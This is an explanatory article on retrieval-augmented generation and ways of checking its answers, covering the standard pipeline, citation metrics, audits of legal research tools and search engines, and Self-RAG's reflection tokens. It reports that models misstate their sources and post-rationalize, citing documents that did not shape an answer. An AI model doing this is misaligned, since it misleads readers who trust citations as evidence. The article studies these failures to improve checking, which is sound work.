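# Retrieval-augmented generation and the checking of its answers: Self-RAG and other self-reflective methods compared

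## How does retrieval-augmented generation work?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. A program called the retriever searches a collection for short passages that look relevant. A language model, called the generator, then writes an answer with those passages in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The technique suits questions about information that is not in models' training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to such knowledge.

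The standard pipeline ends when the generator has written its answer, without checking that answer against the retrieved passages. Researchers have proposed many ways to add this check, including Self-RAG, which has the model assess both the passages and its own output.

### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout that text, so models rarely get them wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but the model still assigns probabilities to dates, so a wrong date can appear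 in the same well-formed sentence as a right one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a lower bound on errors of this kind. They showed that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if a fifth of those in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no mistakes.

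Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their analysis also covers models that search for documents. Retrieval gives a model access to more facts, but it does not remove the incentive to guess.

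In a hypothetical case, a user asks who runs a certain bank. The collection contains a passage that reads, "Rao became chief executive of the bank in 2010 and stepped down in 2015." The system drafts the answer "Rao has run the bank since 2010" and cites the passage. The name and year match the source and the link works, but the answer is wrong because Rao stepped down in 2015.

### From documents to a cited answer

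Before any question arrives, a program cuts the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words with no overlap. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file-search tool uses passages of 800 tokens by default, and each shares 400 tokens with its neighbour. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate related information. If a cut fell just after "2010" in the document about the bank, Rao's appointment and departure would be in different passages, and the retriever might fetch only the appointment.

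An encoder, which is a neural network, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (256 by default in OpenAI's tool). It is trained to give similar vectors to texts on similar topics. The system stores the vectors in an index built for fast search.

When the question comes in, an encoder converts it into a vector too. The system then scores each passage by the dot product, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Matching by meaning can connect "who runs the bank" with "chief executive", although they share no words. It does less well on rare strings such as surnames and product codes. Older keyword methods, the best known being BM25, handle those better because they count exact matches. Tang and colleagues describe a combination of vector and keyword search as a robust default, since the two fail in different cases. Many systems then run a reranker,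 a slower model that reorders the top passages.

The system computes all of these scores by comparing a passage with the question, before it generates an answer. The passage about Rao deserves a high score because it is relevant, and a careful reader could learn from it that Rao no longer runs the bank.

The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10, and OpenAI's tool supplies up to 20. A larger k makes it more likely that the needed passage is present, but long inputs take more computation, and models tend to make poor use of material in the middle.

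Next, the system adds the passages to the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a simple pipeline that puts five passages into a prompt for GPT-5, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the context. The model then writes its answer token by token, as usual. The passages change how likely each token is, but nothing in this procedure restricts the answer to what they contain.

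A retrieval-augmented system needs an extra instruction or extra software to produce citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, numbered the passages in the prompt and told the model to put the numbers after its statements. Anthropic's citation feature splits the supplied documents into sentences so that the model can cite precise places. In *Citations*, a page of developer documentation, Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real location in those documents. This rules out invented sources, but it would not flag the draft about Rao, because that draft's citation points to a real passage.

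The pipeline ends with generation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical RAG system in seven stages, and its sample code returns the answer and citations as soon as the generator produces them.

### The 2020 formulation

Lewis and colleagues wrote the procedure as a probability model. The retriever gives each passage a probability:

$$p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

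Here x is the question, z is a passage, and η stands for the retriever's parameters. A passage encoder produces the vector **d**(z), and a question encoder produces **q**(x). The expression in the brackets is the dot product of these two vectors. The exponential function makes every score positive and widens the gaps between scores, and the sign ∝ means that each result is divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. If there are only two passages, with dot products of 3 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

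The probability of an answer is then a sum over the top k passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The answer y consists of N tokens, where y_i is the token at position i and y_{1:i-1} is everything before it. The generator's parameters are θ. The product is the probability that the generator writes the whole answer given the question and one passage. The sum averages these probabilities, weighting each passage by the retriever's estimate of its relevance. If the generator gives an answer a probability of 0.5 with the better passage and 0.1 with the other, the total is 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.45. The formula is approximate because it ignores every passage outside the top k. A variant called RAG-Token computes the sum separately for each token, so different words of one answer can draw on different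 passages.

No term in the formula measures whether the answer y follows from the passage z. The retriever's probability does not include y, and the generator's probability measures only how likely the model is to write y after receiving z. That likelihood may be high because z states y, but it may also be high because the model's parameters already favoured y, or because y is an ordinary way to continue from a name and a date, as in "Rao has run the bank since 2010".

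Training does not supply the missing term either. Lewis and colleagues minimised −log p(y | x) over pairs of questions and reference answers, without labels for which passages should be retrieved. They tuned the question encoder and the generator but left the passage encoder fixed, since changing it would have meant rebuilding the index. A passage gains weight during training whenever it makes the reference answer more probable. This favours passages that contain the answer, but the objective rewards only matching the reference answer.

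The generator learned to depend on its passages. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leader positions whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from either date. When the index and leaders were from the same year, the system answered 70% correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. Accuracy dropped to 12% with the 2018 index and 2016 leaders, and to 4% with the 2016 index and 2018 leaders. On Natural Questions, a test made up of real Google queries, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Those answers had to come largely from the parameters. The passages therefore strongly influence the output, but the parameters also contribute, and nobody can tell from a given sentence how much came from each.

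### How present systems differ

Few systems now train the two components together. Tang and colleagues define RAG in terms of a frozen language model, one whose parameters stay as they are, and describe pasting the passages into its prompt as the default. This works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including commercial models whose parameters are secret. In the notation of 2020, the answer's probability becomes

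$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_k, y_{1:i-1})$$

The formula no longer includes the sum over passages or the retriever's probability, so once a passage is among the top k, its score no longer weights the answer. The generator can now combine passages, for instance one on Rao's departure and another on the appointment of a successor. However, it is harder to trace where an answer came from, which RAG-Token made roughly possible because one could calculate how much weight each passage carried for each word. Search agents, which are models that decide for themselves what to look up and when to stop, change how the passages are found but still have no term for whether the passages support the answer.

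### Support and correctness

A passage *supports* a claim if someone who read only that passage would conclude that the claim is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by putting "According to the passage" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. "According to the passage, Rao has run the bank since 2010" fails, because the passage gives 2015 as the year Rao left. The test also fixes the time at which the claim is interpreted, which matters here because the same sentence would have passed if spoken in 2012.

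A passage can support a claim that it doesn't state directly. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, so it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. Whether a passage supports a claim is less clear when the inference needs outside knowledge. For example, the running times of three films add up to 558 minutes, but a reader has to know that the films make up "The Lord of the Rings" to accept that figure for the trilogy.

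*Correctness* is whether a claim is true, whatever the passages contain. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left it out of their test because a source can be mistaken.

Programs usually approximate the test for support with natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Here the passage is the first text and the claim is the second. The table shows the labels for four sentences that all cite the passage about Rao, assuming that Okafor runs the bank today.

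| Sentence | NLI label | Supported? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao has run the bank since 2010. | contradiction | no | no |
| Rao ran the bank from 2010 to 2015. | entailment | yes | yes |
| Okafor runs the bank. | neutral | no | yes |
| Rao stepped down in 2015 (if the passage has the year wrong and Rao left in 2016). | entailment | yes | no |

Many systems reduce the three labels to two. Gao and colleagues used a model that outputs 1 for entailment and 0 for everything else, so a sentence that the passage contradicts gets the same label as one that the passage doesn't address.

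### Reliance

*Reliance* is whether the model drew a claim from the passage it cites. Exactly the same draft about Rao could have arisen in two ways. The generator may have taken the name and the year from the passage and dropped the second half of the sentence. Or its training text may have included a 2012 news story about Rao, the bank's head since 2010, in which case the generator drew the answer from its parameters and added the citation afterwards.

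Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "post-rationalization" to mean citing a document that did not influence the statement. They call a citation "faithful" if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Other papers use "faithfulness" for support alone. Some systems cannot rely on the sources they cite, because they write the answer first and search for sources later.

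The text doesn't show whether a model relied on a passage, so researchers test this by changing the input. One can alter the year in the passage about Rao and see whether the answer changes too. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, changed a passage that the model had not cited. Asked who plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight", their model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the episode summary, although the better source, the article about Ledger, was still in the prompt. The added words gave the summary some relevant text, but it never mentioned the film. The case shows that a few matching words can change which source a model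 cites, though it leaves open where the model got Ledger's name.

Lewis and colleagues found signs that their system used both retrieved text and knowledge stored in the generator's parameters within a single sentence. When it wrote a quiz clue naming two of Hemingway's novels, the weight on the relevant passage was high at the start of each title, then spread more evenly across the passages after the first token. The generator could apparently finish the titles from its parameters. It also completed "The Sun Also Rises" when the researchers gave it the words "The Sun" without a passage.

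### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well citations support a whole answer. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used human judges and counted every sentence about the outside world as needing a source, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with an NLI model.

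Suppose the answer about the bank has three sentences. "Rao has run the bank since 2010" cites the passage about Rao, which does not fully support it. "Its head office is in Leeds" cites a passage that confirms the address. "It lends mainly to farmers" cites nothing. Only the sentence about Leeds has full support, so recall is one third. One of the two citations supports its sentence, so precision is one half. If the system also cited the passage about Rao for the sentence about Leeds, recall would not change, but precision would fall to one third.

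Citations that support only part of a sentence are harder to count. The sentence about Rao makes two claims, that Rao took over in 2010 and that Rao is still in charge, and the passage supports only the first. Liu and colleagues give credit for a partly supporting citation only if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and no single one does so alone. For example, a sentence on the health benefits of cycling might cite one page for the heart and another for cholesterol, and both citations would count. The citation for Rao does not count, because no other cited source supports the claim that Rao is still in charge.

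Both measures check only whether the cited passages support the answer. Gao and colleagues tried a system that copied the first two sentences of the top passage as its answer and cited that passage. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but its answers covered little of what the questions asked.

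## Which checks does the standard pipeline leave out, and what errors result?

The standard pipeline searches once and writes once, without checking its work along the way or afterwards. A careful researcher asked who runs the bank would check the work at several points before answering. The table lists six of these checks and the result of each for the draft "Rao has run the bank since 2010", which cites the passage about Rao's appointment and departure.

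| Check | Question | Result for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Does the question call for a search? | Yes. The head of a bank can change. |
| Relevance | Are the passages about the question? | Yes. The passage names a chief executive of this bank. |
| Sufficiency | Do the passages contain enough to answer? | No. The passage names no successor. |
| Support | Does the evidence support each claim? | No. Rao stepped down in 2015. |
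| Citation | Does each citation lead to a passage that supports the claim? | No. The cited passage contradicts it. |
| Source | Is the source itself right? | Yes, if Rao did leave in 2015. |

The pipeline runs a search for every question, whether or not it needs one. In *SoK*, a survey of newer designs, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) count this as a weakness because unnecessary passages can make an answer worse. The question about the bank does need a search, so searching automatically did no harm there.

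The standard pipeline only partly checks relevance. The retriever ranks passages by score, but it passes the k highest-scoring ones to the generator even when nothing in the collection is relevant to the question. The generator then writes its answer from those passages.

The passage about Rao is relevant but not sufficient. A researcher who read it would search again, perhaps for appointments made in 2015. The generator cannot search again, because retrieval finishes before generation starts. According to Mishra and colleagues, this order leads to false statements when the passages lack needed information. With this passage alone, the best answer is that Rao left in 2015 and that the documents do not name a successor.

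When the retrieved passages lack information the answer needs, a complete answer must include claims they do not support. Even when the passages contain everything needed, the generator can misrepresent their content. A system that checks only the passages will therefore miss some errors in its answers.

A system can make a claim that the retrieved passages support but cite the wrong passage. Suppose the retriever had also found a passage naming Okafor as the current chief executive, and the system wrote "Okafor runs the bank" but cited the passage about Rao. The claim would be supported, but a reader who followed the citation would find nothing about Okafor.

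Checking the source requires information from outside the retrieved text. The other checks would miss a wrong year in the passage about Rao, but a researcher might catch it by looking at the bank's annual report. A source can also go out of date, as a 2012 news story about Rao would have.

### Errors in legal research tools

Lawyers need answers they can trace to a source, and companies have sold them retrieval-augmented tools on that promise. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The makers had presented retrieval as a remedy for hallucinations, false statements that a language model generates. LexisNexis, for instance, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

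The researchers put 202 questions to each tool between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, which kept them from choosing questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date. Another 30 asked for a plain fact, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

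The team scored the responses by hand, counting one as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source for a key claim that the source did not support. An overruled case did not count as support, even if its text matched the claim. Another rater, who worked only from the written instructions, rescored 48 of the responses and reached the same verdict on 85% of them.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and was accurate on 42%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete, meaning that they gave no usable answer or cited nothing for their main claims. It searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often lacked the material it needed. Measuring these rates per response puts Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage,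 because its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more opportunities for error.

The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and infer what had gone wrong. They could not see exactly which passages the model had received, so the causes they identified are only likely explanations. For each tool, the table gives the share of hallucinated responses to which each cause contributed. A response can have several causes.

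| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply, or no longer applies | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Checks for relevance and sufficiency are meant to catch poor retrieval. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. Ask Practical Law AI, asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. The wording of the question led to the wrong subject, and finding the right one required some legal reasoning before the search.

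Similarity search can also return a source for something that does not exist. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real case decided by another judge. The plaintiff was named William Luther, and the document used the word "judge" often, which probably put its vector close to that of the question. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that its link led to a real document.

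Most of the errors in Westlaw's tool had a different cause. The retrieved documents often looked relevant, but the answer misreported them. In one case, a court had described the defendant company's announcement that it would recognise its users' intellectual property in a computer game, and the tool attributed that position to the court. Comparing the claim with the cited passage could have prevented this error, whereas better retrieval would not have.

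One error by Lexis+ AI closely resembles the draft about Rao. The tool described a Missouri law that makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited a case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. It took the description from the judgment's background section and left out the outcome. Cutting documents into passages makes such errors harder to catch. A checker given only the background section would find support for the tool's description, because the ruling appears elsewhere in the judgment.

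A partial check can hide an error. Westlaw's tool sometimes drew statements from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's database marked as no longer good law. If so, the filter left the doubtful claim in the answer and removed the citation that would have been the reader's easiest way to find the mistake.

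The percentages describe the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, advises caution because the products seem to have changed since. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary use. The tests do show that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, although the advertising suggested it had, and that the remaining errors came from several stages of the pipeline.

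### Errors in search engines and in recent models

An earlier audit looked at the same problem in search engines for the general public. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, questions just posted on Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Human judges read the answers and the cited pages.

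On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. A true sentence without a citation also counts as unsupported, so the first figure doesn't measure how often the answers were factually wrong. But some sentences misstated their sources. One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The NASA page it cited reported that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time.

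Readers could not rely on their impression of an answer to spot such problems. The judges also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, and these ratings fell as citation precision rose (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, since an engine that copies a page usually cites it correctly but may include irrelevant sentences.

Those engines ran on models that newer ones have long since surpassed. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested fifteen systems, including much stronger models, on short factual questions. Seven were large models that developers access through a programming interface (API), including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were search agents. The researchers switched off live search and supplied the passages themselves.

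In one part of the experiment, the supplied text included a passage that supported the right answer, so retrieval had succeeded by design and any remaining errors arose in generation or scoring. Each figure below is an average over the seven API models. The range covers two instructions and three positions of the answer within the passage.

| Question set | Accuracy with a supporting passage |
|---|---|
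| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 89.0% to 91.5% |
| SearchQA (questions paired with search results) | 87.6% to 89.4% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents) | 84.9% to 86.5% |

These models failed to correctly answer roughly one question in ten, and failed somewhat more often when they had to combine facts. Scoring accounts for part of this, because a program compared each answer with the expected wording and could miss a correct answer written differently. Human reviewers looked at 150 answers from across the experiments that the program could not match. They judged nine to be correct and 71 to be hedged, so some of the failures were evasive answers rather than false ones.

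The models here had to answer in a short phrase, but the legal and medical questions that people put to such tools often need several paragraphs. The figures cannot be compared directly with the 17% and 33% from the legal study, which counted a long response if it contained even one false claim.

### Citing a source for an answer the model already had

A check for support would stop the draft about Rao, because the passage contradicts it. The check would not detect post-rationalization when the cited document happens to support the claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers from its parameters that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that gives the same answer.

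Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained for retrieval-augmented generation. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages, and collected its answers and citations. They then added short phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other documents and ran the model again with the altered documents in the prompt. A bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so a model that used its documents properly should not have cited a document because of the added phrase.

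Wallat and colleagues added the phrase to three kinds of document and measured how often the model cited the altered document when it repeated its earlier statement. It did so in 12% of cases (116 of 936) for random documents, 57% for documents that it had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for other information. They conclude that the model often generates an answer first and then cites a document with matching words.

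The result is suggestive, but the higher figures may overstate the problem. Adding the missing phrase to a document on the same topic might make the document support the claim, and citing it would then be reasonable. The experiment also covers only one model, in a compressed version, and assumes that an added document does not change how the model arrives at its answer. Wallat and colleagues say that testing this assumption would require looking at the model's internal states.

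A support check could catch many of the citations in this experiment, since a stray phrase at the end of an unrelated document supports no claim. It would pass the citation for Berlin, because that document does support the answer. Such a citation is arguably harmless for simple facts, since readers can open the document and confirm the answer. But in law or medicine, the documents can be hard to interpret, and readers may treat the citation itself as a sign that the answer came from the source. Their trust is then misplaced, because the model could have given the same answer without the document.

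Whether a model takes its answer from the retrieved text or from its parameters also matters when the facts change. If it names Rao from its parameters and then searches for a citation, its answers will be well sourced only until Rao leaves.

### Following a document that is wrong

Relying on the documents also has a risk, because they can be wrong. In the main part of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer for a false one it finds in a passage.

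The researchers first asked each model the questions without any documents and noted which ones it answered correctly. For each question, they then took a passage that supported the right answer and edited one statement to support a specific wrong answer of the same type, which they call the foil. In an invented example, they replace "Northbridge" with "Southbridge" in "The Aster Institute was founded in Northbridge in 1984". The model then answered the question again with the edited passage in its prompt.

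The *misleading rate* is the share of previously correct answers that the foil replaced:

$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the answer to } q \text{ matches the foil and not the right answer}\right]$$

Here K is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents, and |K| is the size of that set. The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a model answered 800 questions correctly without documents and then gave the foil for 160 of them, its misleading rate would be 20%. Questions that the model got wrong without documents are excluded, so the rate separates the effect of the bad passage from gaps in the model's knowledge.

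The researchers used two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer from them even if they appeared mistaken. The soft instruction allowed the model to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows the misleading rates on TriviaQA, averaged over the three positions of the answer in the passage.

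| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Average of seven API models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The strict instruction asks the model to follow the documents, so some effect is expected, and the results under the soft instruction are more informative. Even with permission to reject the passage, the API models abandoned about one correct answer in ten. The search agents abandoned more than a third, but the comparison does not show whether their training caused this, because they differ from the other systems in other ways too.

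The position of the false statement in the passage also mattered. Under the strict instruction, the average rate for all fifteen systems on TriviaQA was 37.0% when the answer came near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A follow-up with 300 questions and two models confirmed that the end had the strongest effect under this instruction, but did not establish a difference between the beginning and the middle.

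A support check would pass nearly all of these errors. Human reviewers found that 94.6% of 1,000 edited passages supported the false answer. Someone who read only such a passage would accept that answer, and a citation to the passage would be accurate. Only a check on the source could reveal the mistake, for example by comparing the passage with other documents or with the answer the model gave without retrieval.

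The soft instruction is a crude check of this second kind. When the passages were correct, accuracy on the three main question sets was nearly the same under both instructions. However, the experiment counts only cases in which the model was right and the document wrong. Many organisations use retrieval for the opposite case, in which the document is newer than the model's training data. A model that relied on its own knowledge about the bank might reject a correct passage about Okafor and answer "Rao" instead.

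Telling a model to trust its documents more does not necessarily help in that case either. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test on 500 questions with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The strict instruction raised the rate at which false passages replaced right answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. It made no clear difference to how often correct passages repaired wrong answers (−2.1 and +0.1 points). Larger models may behave differently.

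### How much retrieval still helps

Despite these errors, systems usually do better with documents than without them. In the legal study, GPT-4 answered the same questions without retrieval and hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% and Westlaw's tool on 33%.

Part of that advantage came from answering less often. For a lawyer who has received an answer, the right comparison excludes refusals. By that measure, Magesh and colleagues found that answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Declining to answer can be correct when the retrieved passages are insufficient, but it does not make the remaining answers more reliable.

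The medical part of the experiment by Zhou and colleagues is a more recent comparison. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, first without documents and then with passages that supported the right option.

| System | Without documents | With documents, strict instruction | With documents, soft instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
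| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% | 86.3% | 84.2% |
| Average of seven API models | 87.8% | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| Average of four small open models | 59.1% | 80.1% | 79.4% |

With the strict instruction, GPT-5.6's error rate fell from 8.8% to 3.2%. The small models gained most, since they lacked more of the information in the passages. The test on 500 trivia questions is consistent with this. Given correct passages, the two small models correctly answered 70% to 73% of the questions they had got wrong without passages.

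These gains depend on passages that the researchers chose because they supported the right answer. A working retriever will sometimes miss such a passage or return a misleading one, so the gains should be smaller in practice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with documents under both instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with them under the soft one. Even a helpful passage can lower accuracy on a question that a model can already answer, which is a reason to check whether a search is needed before running one.

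## How does Self-RAG make a model check its own sentences, and how well did it work?

Self-RAG moves several of these checks into the language model. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write special symbols called reflection tokens among the words of its answer. The tokens record whether the next sentence needs a search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence and whether the answer is useful. The model writes several versions of each sentence, and a program chooses between them using the probabilities of these tokens.

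### The four reflection tokens

A reflection token is an extra entry in the model's vocabulary that the model generates in the same way as a word. There are four types, each with its own set of values.

| Token | What it judges | Based on | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | whether to search before the next sentence | the question and the answer so far | yes, no, continue |
| IsRel | whether a passage helps with the question | the question and the passage | relevant, irrelevant |
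| IsSup | whether the passage supports the sentence | the question, the passage and the sentence | fully supported, partially supported, no support |
| IsUse | whether the answer is helpful | the question and the answer | 5 (best) to 1 |

Asai and colleagues defined these values in instructions for GPT-4, which supplied the first labels. Under the instructions, the question "What is the capital of France?" calls for a search because a document could still help, but finding the area of a circle doesn't call for one. The value "continue" applies when the model can write a sentence from a passage it already has.

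A sentence is "fully supported" only if all its information comes from the passage. It is "partially supported" if a major part of it is missing from the passage. "No support" covers sentences that the passage contradicts or does not address, so IsSup merges the same two NLI labels as Gao and colleagues did. GPT-4 is also instructed to ignore outside knowledge about whether the sentence is true, so IsSup measures support and not correctness.

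IsUse rates how helpful an answer seems, whether or not it is factual. In one example from the instructions, a user asks who the UK prime minister is as of 2023, and the answer is that Boris Johnson held the post from 2019 to 2022. That is true, but it gets 2 out of 5 because it does not name the current prime minister.

These tokens cover need, relevance and support, three of the six checks that a careful researcher would make. IsSup also works as a citation check, since Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage and cites that passage. No token tests whether the source is right, and none directly tests whether the passages contain enough to answer the question.

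### How the model learned to write the tokens

Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label samples from existing collections of questions and answers because labelling them by hand would have cost too much. They obtained 12,594 labels for Retrieve, 19,317 for IsRel, 11,181 for IsSup and 3,831 for IsUse.

They then trained a smaller model, the critic, to reproduce these labels. The critic started from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They could use it to label a much larger training set without paying for GPT-4 each time.

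That set had 145,619 examples. About 92,000 were general instructions, such as a request for a poem about a sunset, and the rest came from question sets that require factual knowledge. Every example already included an answer, and the critic and a retriever added tokens and passages to it:

1. The critic decides whether the question calls for a search. If it does not, the critic only adds an IsUse rating at the end of the answer.
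2. If it does, the retriever looks for passages, using both the question and the finished answer as its query.
3. A program splits the answer into sentences, and the critic decides which of them need evidence.
4. For each of those sentences, the critic labels the passages with IsRel and IsSup. The program inserts a relevant passage that supports the sentence at least partly. If there is none, it inserts a passage at random, along with its poor labels.
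5. The critic rates the whole answer with IsUse.

In one finished example, the question asks for the two types of computer memory. A sentence defining primary memory follows an encyclopedia passage and is labeled "fully supported". The next sentence, which says that primary memory is fast but loses its data when the power goes off, follows a passage on semiconductor memory and is labeled "partially supported".

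The critic's work ends there. Asai and colleagues trained the generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on the annotated text:

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)} \log p_{\mathcal{M}}(y, r \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, y is the text of the answer, r is the reflection tokens, 𝓜 is the generator, and 𝔼 is an average over the training examples. This objective is ordinary next-token prediction, with the reflection tokens treated as part of the text. It excludes the words of the inserted passages, so the generator learns to use passages but not to write them.

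Self-RAG is trained without reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward is used to adjust its parameters. The original training objective contains no reward, although *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which still uses the 7B model as a strong baseline, describes the training as partly reinforcement learning. Asai and colleagues labeled the text in advance because this takes much less compute.

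The generator therefore also learned from unsupported sentences, because the training objective teaches it to label them but not to avoid them. In an example about delegating tasks, a sentence about a graphic designer follows an irrelevant passage on software design workshops. Training on this example makes the model more likely to label such a passage "irrelevant", but also more likely to write the unsupported sentence.

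The search in step 2 could also use the complete answer as part of its query, whereas the finished system has only the question and the previous sentence. The passages it finds may therefore fit less well than the ones in training.

### How Self-RAG writes an answer

Before each sentence, the model assigns probabilities to the values of Retrieve. The program runs a search if

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

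The threshold δ is 0.2 for most tasks. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.6, "yes" has one third of their combined probability. That is above 0.2, so the program searches even though "no" is more likely. Raising the threshold leads to fewer searches.

*Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates Self-RAG with a short program that fetches five passages whenever the retrieval token appears, adds them to the prompt and lets the model continue. The program shows the search on demand but not the comparison of sentences. In the full method, the model processes each passage separately, usually five or ten of them. It labels the passage with IsRel, writes one candidate sentence from it, then adds IsSup and IsUse.

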